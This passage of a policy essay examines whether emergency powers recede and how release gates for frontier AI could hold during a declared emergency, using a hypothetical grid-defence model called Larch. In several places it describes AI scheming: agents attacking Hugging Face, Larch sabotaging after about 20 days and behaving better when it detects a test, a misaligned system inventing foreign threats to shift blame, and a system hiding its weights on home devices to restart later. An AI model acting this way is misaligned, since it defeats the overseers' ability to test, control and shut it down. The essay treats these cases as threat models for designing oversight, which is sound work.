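| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Voluntary | October release cancelled |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadlines on December 31 |
| External audits under the accord | Contractual, once a company hires an auditor | Due by December 31 |
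| Duty to report breaches to the federal government | Legal, if Congress passes it | Task force is considering it |

An audit contract can require the company to open its records, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. In June, Representative Lori Trahan said there was "no federal law on the books" governing how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful AI systems, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. There was still no such law after the incidents of the following months.

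### Did the incidents cause the tightening?

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities in early August, about two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The admission doesn't appear to have prompted the framework, which Trump had ordered on June 2 and officials finished by the original deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

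The administration had begun to change its mind even earlier. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that leading AI companies were already cooperating with a White House oversight effort by May 5. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributes much of the change to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April, a warning about what a model could do that came before any accident had happened.

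The accord and the task force are more plausible effects of the incidents, because they came afterwards and the accord mentions unintended hacking. But there were other pressures by then. Altman and Amodei had called for slower development, and anger over data centres was affecting the midterm elections.

Trump didn't present the accord as a response to danger. He had called fears about AI a "hoax", and CNN reports that he considers outpacing China and protecting AI's economic gains more important than public concern. A few days before the signing, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Kupor argued that slowing down wouldn't stop America's adversaries from advancing.

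### Blaming the AI and blaming a rival

Incidents blamed on AI may tighten release gates, while threats blamed on a rival or an enemy may loosen them. The table checks this pattern against the main events of 2026.

| Event | What people blamed or feared | Effect | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: Pentagon creates its Barrier Removal Board | Falling behind adversaries | Looser | Yes |
| February: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Less careful competitors | Looser | Yes |
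| May to June: federal review window falls from 90 days to 30 | Falling behind China | Looser | Yes, though the review was voluntary |
| June: Commerce Department restricts Claude Fable 5 | Foreign use of a model that could help hackers | Stricter | No |
| August: OpenAI announces its first training pause | Its own agents, and Astra's abilities | Stricter | Partly |
| September 3: OpenAI starts to release Astra | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July | Release went ahead | No, or only weakly |
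| September 20: OpenAI begins its second pause | Its own research model | Stricter | Yes |
| September 29: White House accord | Rogue agents, among other things | Stricter, but not binding | Partly |

The shorter review window is good evidence for the claim about rivals. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg joined Sacks in lobbying Trump against the 90-day version, arguing that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Industry executives had wanted a window of about two weeks. OpenAI supported the original order, so the companies were divided.

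The Fable order is the most important exception. Officials were worried about foreigners there too, but they responded with a restriction, and the difference seems to be what they feared a foreigner would do. A release gate looks like a handicap to officials who fear that a rival will build a better model, but like a defence to those who fear that an enemy will use an American one. The pattern holds up better if "threats blamed on a rival" means only fear of falling behind.

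OpenAI released Astra under stricter safeguards and withheld the model's most advanced hacking abilities from most users, so the release isn't evidence that the company loosened its rules. But the timing shows that the tightening was limited, because the attack delayed some of OpenAI's work and the company was still releasing its most capable model yet about seven weeks later.

The pattern may instead reflect who was making the decisions. Companies did most of the tightening in 2026, and government officials did much of the loosening. OpenAI was embarrassed, had the technical details and could stop its own training, so it might have paused no matter what people blamed. There were too few events to separate the effect of blame from the effect of who was deciding.

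If blame does matter, a misaligned system would have a reason to shift it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility. Nobody seems to have loosened a release gate during those five days. But if the evidence had pointed to Chinese hackers and OpenAI had never found its agents' messages, officials might have asked for stronger American models as soon as possible. In the takeover scenarios, U3 and Agent-5 both benefit from foreign threats they invent.

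### Small accidents and large ones

The incidents of 2026 did limited harm, and companies could repair most of it, for example by replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding servers. OpenAI says the July attack didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

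The pauses also did little harm to anyone except OpenAI. In the formula for whether a test is worth its delay, d, the daily loss from waiting, was mostly lost research time. No patient or power station depended on the research models that OpenAI stopped, and customers kept the products they already had. Pausing is harder for the people in charge in the takeover stories. In the Sable story, for example, patients die every day that Sable-mini stays off.

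The two pauses are also weak evidence that developers would hold back under competitive pressure, because they lasted only about 25 days in total and the first left much of OpenAI's research running. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads DeepCent by two months, so a similar delay would use up about 40% of its lead. Leaders who will accept that delay after a break-in might not accept a pause with no end date.

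A catastrophe could tighten or loosen release requirements much more than the incidents of 2026 did. If an AI agent shut down a region's electricity and people died, Congress might take only weeks to pass the mandatory reviews it had left in committee for months. But if hospitals, banks and grid operators already relied on the same model, switching it off could do more damage than the original failure, and officials might keep it running while its developer looked for a fix.

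## Do emergency powers recede? The theories and the evidence

If Congress mandated reviews of frontier models after a catastrophe and a president set them aside during the next one, would the reviews come back? Lawyers and economists have argued for decades about whether governments give up the powers they gain in emergencies, mostly with wars, terrorism and economic depressions in mind.

### Who decides that the rules don't apply

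The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that no law can describe every emergency in advance, so whoever can declare that the normal rules no longer apply has more power than the rules do. If Schmitt was right, careful drafting can't make a release gate secure. The official authorized to declare a grid emergency would control Larch's 30-day test, whatever the rest of the law required.

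Schmitt later joined the Nazi party, and in *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) tries to rescue the idea of emergency powers from him. Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, argues that terrorists rarely threaten a stable democracy's existence, but that an attack can cause panic. He thinks emergency powers should let the government reassure people and prevent a second attack, and then end.

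Under Ackerman's proposal, a president could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature wasn't in session. Legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months by majority vote. Continuing it would take 60% of them for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. Legislators who were afraid to look weak after an attack could vote for the emergency twice, then say that the president had things under control and vote to end it. The president would also have a reason to use the powers mildly, because he would soon need his opponents' votes. Ackerman admits that no such scheme would survive years of constant attacks.

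He took some inspiration from the Roman Republic. In a crisis, a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months, but couldn't appoint himself. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years and none of them overstayed. (Sulla and Caesar later revived the title without the time limit.)

Oren Gross, another legal scholar, would rather have officials break the law openly than stretch it. An official who thought a disaster required it would act illegally, say so, and answer for it afterwards, when the public could either forgive the act or let the courts punish it. The law would stay as it was, with no precedent for the next official to use. Ackerman objects that officials who had treated lawbreaking as a virtue might stir up more panic so they could keep doing it. Gross's idea also assumes that someone will be able to hold the official to account later, which is reasonable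 for an illegal arrest but not for the release of an Agent-4.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend American judges' usual practice of deferring to the president in emergencies. Their *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) argues that a government facing a serious threat needs to act quickly, so restrictions that would be intolerable in normal times can become worthwhile. One could argue the same way for skipping a safety test when each day of delay does great harm. Their *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* adds that democracy is no more likely to fail during an emergency than at other times, and that judges are less able to correct such failures during an emergency.

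### How the ratchet works

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs used the word "ratchet", a wheel that can turn only one way, to explain why the American government had grown so much. A passage from the book, quoted in Lanke (2014), divides each crisis into five stages. Government starts at its normal size, expands when the crisis begins, and stays large while the crisis lasts. It then shrinks, but settles at a new normal size above the old one.

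Higgs and Twight trace the process through several crises in *National Emergency and the Erosion of Private Property Rights*. During the First World War, the US government took over the railways, fixed prices and supported trade unions so that strikes wouldn't interrupt production. It returned the railways to their owners in 1920 but regulated them much more closely than before the war, and taxes stayed above prewar levels. During the Great Depression, President Roosevelt's officials revived the wartime labour policy in a law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. Congress soon passed another law to preserve the first one's rules on collective bargaining. The Second World War brought further controls, and by 1948 the country had a peacetime draft.

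Higgs and Twight give several reasons why the government doesn't give up all of its emergency powers. Officials get better at running the controls and at placating people who complain. Critics who warned that the controls would lead to tyranny look foolish when they don't. Some people build successful careers inside the new system. Most importantly, the public gets used to the new system, and too few people still want the old one enough to fight for it.

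The same could happen to Larch's test. Suppose the government suspends it for 90 days and nothing visibly goes wrong. By the end, grid operators depend on Larch, officials have a quick procedure they like, and anyone who predicted sabotage seems alarmist. The 30-day test might return on schedule, but few people would insist on all 30 days. Vaughan's account of NASA describes a similar change in what people accept, although no emergency caused it.

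### Is there a catch on the wheel?

Posner and Vermeule object that the theory doesn't explain what lets powers rise but stops them from falling. If people know that temporary powers become permanent, they should refuse to grant them or insist on limits. Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than a series of emergencies does. They also point out that individual rights may have expanded over the same period, which a theory of steady loss would not predict.

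Higgs and Twight had already proposed that changed public attitudes keep powers from receding, so the objection is stronger against legal writers who merely assert that powers never recede. But attitudes are hard to measure. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008), Higgs complains that his fellow economists looked only at government spending and missed changes in the government's scope and power. His example is the generation of Americans who worked in the War Department and similar offices during the Second World War, then returned to their law firms and universities with useful contacts and a taste for power, and shaped foreign policy for decades. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can respond to evidence that a power has lapsed by saying that its influence survives in people's attitudes.

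Many emergency powers did lapse. Higgs and Twight themselves say that most private rights returned after the First World War. Food rationing ended after the Second World War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA reversed its policy on antibody tests within seven weeks of announcing it, and in 2023 President Biden signed a resolution ending the national emergency.

The government can also stop using a power without giving up the authority behind it. Soon after the Second World War, it closed the camps where it had held Japanese Americans. But Ackerman notes that it took until 1976 for a president to declare that the order behind them had ended with the war. Restoring a release gate's test and removing the power to suspend it would likewise be separate steps, and officials might take only the first.

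Vermeule (2008) has since narrowed the disagreement. He accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they get more than rational legislators would give them. A ratchet might even be welcome. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) argue that a crisis can break a political deadlock, and they credit the Civil War with the end of slavery and the Depression with Social Security. By that reasoning, an AI disaster might get mandatory reviews through Congress, and their supporters would want them to stay.

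### Ending an emergency on paper

The United States has tried to make emergencies expire. According to Bunk, a history website, President Nixon declared two emergencies, over a postal strike and the balance of payments, and used them to get around Congress. A Senate inquiry then found that the emergency Roosevelt had declared in 1933 was still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents must also name the statutory powers they will use, but they still decide alone whether there is an emergency.

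The act originally let Congress end an emergency by majority vote, without the president's signature. It also required each house to meet within six months to consider ending the emergency, as the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell* explains. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down this type of congressional veto in an immigration case. Since 1985 Congress has had to pass a joint resolution, according to the Cato Institute, and the president can veto it. In practice, ending an emergency against the president's wishes takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

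In 2019, for example, both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, the Senate by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued. The table applies different rules to the same Senate vote, assuming the House votes the same way.

| Rule | Outcome with 59 of 100 senators opposed |
|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act as passed: a majority can end the emergency | Ends |
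| The act since 1985: ending it takes two-thirds if the president vetoes | Continues |
| Ackerman's first vote: continuing takes a majority | Ends |
| Ackerman's final stage: continuing takes 80% | Ends, and 21 opponents would have been enough |

Renewal has become routine. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that presidents once treated emergencies as temporary and let them expire, though the 1933 emergency doesn't fit that account. Many long emergencies now serve mainly as the legal basis for sanctions on particular foreigners, so a long emergency doesn't always mean that normal government has stopped. Still, the one-year limit by itself does little to end emergencies when the person who benefits from the power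 can also renew it.

### What courts have stopped

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him the power to do so. The government then returned the mills.

The Court reached a similar result in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). According to the American Society of International Law, the rates were a baseline of 10% on all trading partners, up to 25% on Canada and Mexico, and up to 145% on some Chinese goods. The justices held 6–3 that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs (Hickey,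 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). The main point, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, was that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't necessarily include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

So a declared emergency gives the government only the powers that a statute contains, and judges may read those powers narrowly. But the ruling came slowly. Lower courts had decided against the tariffs, then paused their decisions while the case continued (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the government had collected more than $130 billion, and within hours of the ruling it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Tariffs under that law, Section 122 of the Trade Act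 of 1974, at least expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

A wait of about a year may be tolerable for tariffs, because the government can refund the money. In *AI 2027*, only about three months pass between Agent-4's arrival and the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. Even the steel case, which took about two months, would have used up most of that time.

Judges can also end a power after the crisis has passed. Vermeule's *Holmes on Emergencies* describes how Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld emergency rent control in 1921 but turned against it in 1924, treating the existence of an emergency as a fact that a court could check. This is the best reply to the claim that courts always defer to the government. However, someone has to keep bringing cases after most people have lost interest.

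### Other countries

Israel has been under a state of emergency since its founding. Ackerman points out that its parliament can renew the emergency every year by a simple majority, so a fixed term with easy renewal works no better there than in the United States. According to the Gifford Lectures, Colombia suspended its constitution so often that emergency rule replaced normal government.

Individual examples of emergencies that never ended are easy to find, so a comparison across many countries is more useful. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutional emergency provisions with what happened after natural disasters. They found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in a disaster of a given severity. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily. The economists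 had not expected the result on deaths, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

Their study is evidence against assuming that a stronger executive handles disasters better. It is weaker evidence about the ratchet, because deaths and lost rights in the aftermath of a disaster don't show whether powers later returned to their old level. Countries that give the executive such powers may also differ in other ways, such as the quality of their hospitals.

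### What a declaration could do to AI oversight

An American president who declares a national emergency can use more than 100 statutory provisions, according to Defense One's *What Trump Could Do If He Declares a State of Emergency* (2018). Congress wrote them without frontier AI in mind, and the theorists of emergency power discussed here weren't writing about it either, so most applications to AI are inference.

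| What a president might want | Possible legal basis | Who makes the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Waive AI testing before release | None needed now, because federal law requires no such test | Inference from current law |
| Override a state AI law | No obvious one | Inference from the tariff ruling |
| Keep foreigners from using a model | Export controls, which need no new emergency, or perhaps IEEPA | Export controls: published authors, who disagree. IEEPA: inference |
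| Halt a release to everyone | Perhaps powers over communications after declaring a threat of war | Inference, and doubtful |

The law seems to give a president more support for stopping a model than for exempting one from safety rules. IEEPA covers transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so it might support a ban on foreign customers. But it exempts information and informational materials, which might include a chatbot's answers. Using IEEPA to cancel a California developer's duty to publish a safety report would require a much broader reading of the law, and the Supreme Court has just refused to read the word "regulate" as including a power to tax.

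If Congress made testing mandatory, a president who wanted to suspend it would need a waiver in the new law or a creative reading of an old one. The court cases suggest that a creative reading could fail, but only if someone sued. The steel companies and the importers had lost property or money, so they had a reason and a right to sue. A developer whose model gets an exemption has lost nothing, and people who fear the model might struggle to show the specific injury that federal courts require. Judges may therefore be better able to stop a president from blocking a safe release than from allowing a dangerous one.

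The ratchet theory predicts that a crisis will leave the executive with more control over AI, but it doesn't predict whether officials will use that control to tighten safety tests or loosen them. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025. The reporting rule lasted only 15 months, which doesn't fit the theory, but the revocation didn't repeal the act, and a later president with different views could use it again.

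Control has moved towards the White House since then, even without a declared emergency. It has gained influence over CAISSI's staff, and the administration took Claude Fable 5 off the market and then allowed it back within three weeks. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about improvised decisions of this kind, so in their case the application to AI is a published argument. If a declared emergency pushed more of these decisions to the president, a misaligned system that wanted to stay in use would have fewer people to persuade. Agent-4 needed six votes on the Oversight Committee, but would need only one from a president deciding alone. (A president deciding alone could also stop it more easily, as one does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario.)

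## Designing release gates that hold in a declared emergency

Officials may ignore a release gate that has no emergency exception when each day of delay causes more deaths. But if the exception is as broad as "urgent need", people who want to skip the test will claim that their need is urgent.

A release gate can include its own emergency procedure, so that officials in a crisis use a limited waiver instead of suspending the whole rule. The best-known proposals for AI emergencies are meant to stop a system that is already running. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). A release gate, however, needs rules for requests to start using a system early.

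### What an emergency can't remove

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, is a useful legal model. In an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a government may suspend many of the treaty's rights, such as freedom of movement, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend others, including the bans on torture and slavery. It must also tell the other countries in the treaty which rights it has suspended and why, and notify them when the suspension ends.

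The equivalent for Larch would be a short core test that no official could waive, so an emergency could shorten the testing but not remove it. In 24 hours, testers might check whether Larch leaves its monitoring alone during realistic work and stays inside its sandbox, and whether staff can switch it off.

The comparison is limited because even a short test causes delay, while a government loses no time by refraining from torture. A short test also misses problems that take time to appear, such as the sabotage that Larch begins around day 20.

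Testers can do much of the slow work before an emergency, so that officials who need an answer in hours already have results. Apollo Research's new assessment of OpenAI's models, for example, would be too slow to begin during a crisis. Six people will spend four months inside the company, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether hard tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

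OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes collecting evidence even earlier. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and OpenAI aspires to make this a full safety case. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent; the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run; and training stops automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered for too long.

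The commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* welcomes these guidelines but recommends giving the board and technical staff a veto too, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. It also doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

Advance testing takes experts' time on systems that may never be needed in an emergency. The results also go out of date when the developer retrains the model, so each result should count only for the version tested.

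### Who certifies the emergency

The developer, the agency that wants the system and the system itself may all have reasons to exaggerate an emergency. Someone else, preferably two people, should therefore certify that the emergency is real.

The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Missile officers turn their launch keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

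For Larch, the energy regulator and the head of the testing office might both have to confirm that the emergency is real and that Larch could help. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10% of false emergencies. If they judge independently, both will approve only 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1). If they both rely on a briefing that Larch wrote, the figure stays near 10%. They therefore need separate sources, such as grid operators' data for one and independent engineers for the other. The federally funded centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends as assessors, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, already have the secure facilities and technical staff needed.

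Requiring two signatures also blocks more genuine emergency requests. If each official wrongly rejects 5% of them, independently of the other, nearly 10% will fail to get both signatures.

The certificate should name a specific event and the harm that Larch is expected to prevent. A general fear of falling behind a rival shouldn't qualify, since it can last for years. The certificate should also state whether Larch could have caused the emergency.

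### What the exception allows

Even with both signatures, Larch should get only a limited release. The order would list who may use it and for which tasks, and Larch would stay on servers that its developer can switch off. This would limit the damage if the core test missed something.

Choosing the users in a hurry makes mistakes and favouritism more likely. Executive Order 14409 has this problem because it sets no public criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what each organisation does. Officials could then prepare a list before any attack, although an organisation that isn't on it would have to wait for help.

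The permission should also end automatically, perhaps after seven days, so that nobody has to find the courage to end it. Congress sometimes drafts laws this way. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. After three years, the states would get their powers back unless Congress renewed the override. The disadvantage for Larch is that its permission could lapse before the attack ends.

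Renewal should become harder each time, or it will turn into a formality. Ackerman would require a larger legislative majority for each renewal. A release gate could instead require more evidence each time. The full 30-day test would start on the first day of the emergency, and each renewal would depend on the test being on schedule with no serious findings. The exception would never need to outlast the test, because after 30 days Larch would either have passed or failed. This schedule would also guarantee that testers complete the work they skipped. However, they would have to test Larch while the government wants the same experts to fight the attack.

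Finally, officials should publish the order within a day, including its reasons, signatories and end date. They can delay publishing technical details that would help an attacker. Users should also have to report problems. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes such a legal duty for systems already in use, to identify threats such as attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control.

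### Taking the system back

An expiry date is of little use unless someone can switch the system off. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build ways to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that some British MPs support an amendment that would let the government close data centres if an AI system hosted there threatened to cause a large-scale emergency.

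Gruetzemacher compares some shutdown mechanisms to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading in a crash. They work automatically and are easy to reset. He argues that the system should disconnect by default if the mechanism fails. For Larch, this would mean stopping whenever its monitors send no signal.

When a system is working against people, however, Gruetzemacher wants officials to keep it contained until they have verified that the threat is gone, because relaxing containment too early could undo their progress.

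People also have to be willing to use the switch. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know society can cope with it. Grid operators should therefore practise running substations without Larch, even though this takes staff and money. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises similar advice from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which recommends regularly testing the country's readiness with AI companies taking part. The switch also creates a security risk, because attackers who gained control of it could disable the grid's defences.

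### A cyberattack with 72 hours to respond

Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Monday, officials learn that attackers have got into the control networks of several electricity companies and could cut the power by 8 a.m. on Thursday. Larch has just finished training and might find the attackers much faster than people could, but it hasn't begun its 30-day test. The table applies the design to this case, with illustrative deadlines.

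| Time | What the rule permits | What would stop Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 8 a.m. to Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Larch studies copies of network records on an isolated computer, and people check its findings. The 30-day test begins, with the core test as its first day. | Either official refuses to certify the emergency |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | The same work continues while testers review the core test | A failed or unfinished core test |
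| Tuesday, 8 p.m. to Thursday, 8 a.m. | Larch proposes changes to live networks at listed companies, and a person makes each change | A serious alert that nobody clears within 30 minutes, or a failure of the monitoring |
| The following five and a half days | The same access, until the seven-day permission ends | Either official withdraws the certificate |
| After seven days | Renewals of up to seven days, none lasting beyond the 30-day test | A late test or a serious finding |

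The rule keeps Larch from affecting a live network for the first 36 of the 72 hours. If the attackers cut the power early, on Tuesday morning, the rule will have kept Larch out when it might have helped. But Larch can do some useful work from the start, because it can look for intruders in copied records without live access.

The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's monitoring rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert. Larch could so continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is one reason to have a person make every change.

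The core test won't reveal Larch's sabotage. But the copy in the 30-day test starts 36 hours before the copy that works on the grid, so testers should see the sabotage before the working copy reaches the same point. Restarting the working copy every day might give them more warning, if the sabotage depends on how long a copy has been running. Neither precaution helps if Larch recognises the test and behaves better there.

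Officials would also have to rule out Larch as the cause of the attack before giving it live access, which could take longer than they have. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. A developer could determine sooner whether its models caused an attack if it kept records that agents can't alter, or if it trained its models without live internet access, which OpenAI now considers the responsible approach.

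Larch would be much harder to stop in time under a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge for an order. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, so one who noticed it on Monday morning could wait until Thursday morning and still comply.

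### Internal use

Larch's developer might avoid the gate by running Larch on its own servers and sending the results to the electricity companies. The developer could call this internal use, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. The rule should therefore depend on whom the system can affect, wherever it runs.

Some of the proposals already cover internal use. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the act's emergency orders would apply to internal use, and OpenAI's current process requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to test a 14-day wait between finishing a frontier model and using it for research on its successors. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and the 30-day test would be only half finished when the wait ended.

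Internal use is also hard to observe, so enforcing the rule requires people inside the company. Four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, signed agreements in November to assess OpenAI's models during training and internal use. They can publish what they find, but OpenAI may redact confidential information, and the assessors can't block a model. An emergency rule could let them report directly to the officials who certify the emergency.

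### A rival with no gate

A rival state that skips testing could start using its own system on Monday morning. In a single emergency, the 36-hour delay is small compared with OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent, but regular testing puts a developer at a greater disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

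OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that one measure of capability would be perplexity, or how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. These standards could stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over a careful one, but a foreign government might refuse to adopt them.

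China may be less of an exception than the objection implies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the country's existing emergency management system is a foundation for handling AI disasters, and says that a Chinese standards committee's framework recognises loss of control as a threat. However, this doesn't show that China would test a useful model during a war.

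The design would fail if attacks came every week, because the exception would become the normal procedure. A yearly limit on total emergency days would at least force Congress to decide openly whether to change the rule.

### A system that nobody can recall

Switching off a server won't help if the system has already copied itself elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on people's home devices, along with a program that reads the news and restarts the system once officials relax. The emergency exception should therefore never cover an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights or sending them to customers.

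That may not be enough for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking. The better Larch is at finding and defeating intruders, the better it may be at escaping from its own servers. A rule that denied the exception to any model capable of escape could exclude the only model able to stop the attack. The only protection for such models is to finish testing them before an emergency. If nobody has done that, officials may have to accept the damage from the attack. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, goes further and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

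### A president who ignores the rule

No statute can physically stop a president who is willing to break it. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons stops one officer from launching a missile without orders, but it doesn't stop an American president from ordering a launch alone.

A president who wants Larch on the grid still needs its developer and the electricity companies to cooperate. A law could protect them from lawsuits over an emergency deployment on the condition that both officials had certified the emergency. The companies' lawyers would then have a reason to ask for the certificate, much as insurers wanted to see FDA authorization before paying for a COVID-19 test. But a president could punish companies that refused to cooperate, and developers have seen what happened to Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

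Presidents can also abuse a power to stop AI systems. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock, who considers Anthropic's draft fairly reasonable, as saying that the FRONTIER Act's emergency shutdown power is among the easiest parts for a president to use against a company he dislikes. That is a good argument for involving a judge, as Anthropic's draft does. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that an independent evaluator's assessment should support the government's request.

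A judge should also have to approve any order to release Larch without both certificates, and Larch should stay off until the judge decides. If stopping a system requires a judge's approval but releasing one early requires only a president's signature, the law makes it easier to release a system by mistake, which is harder to reverse than stopping one by mistake.
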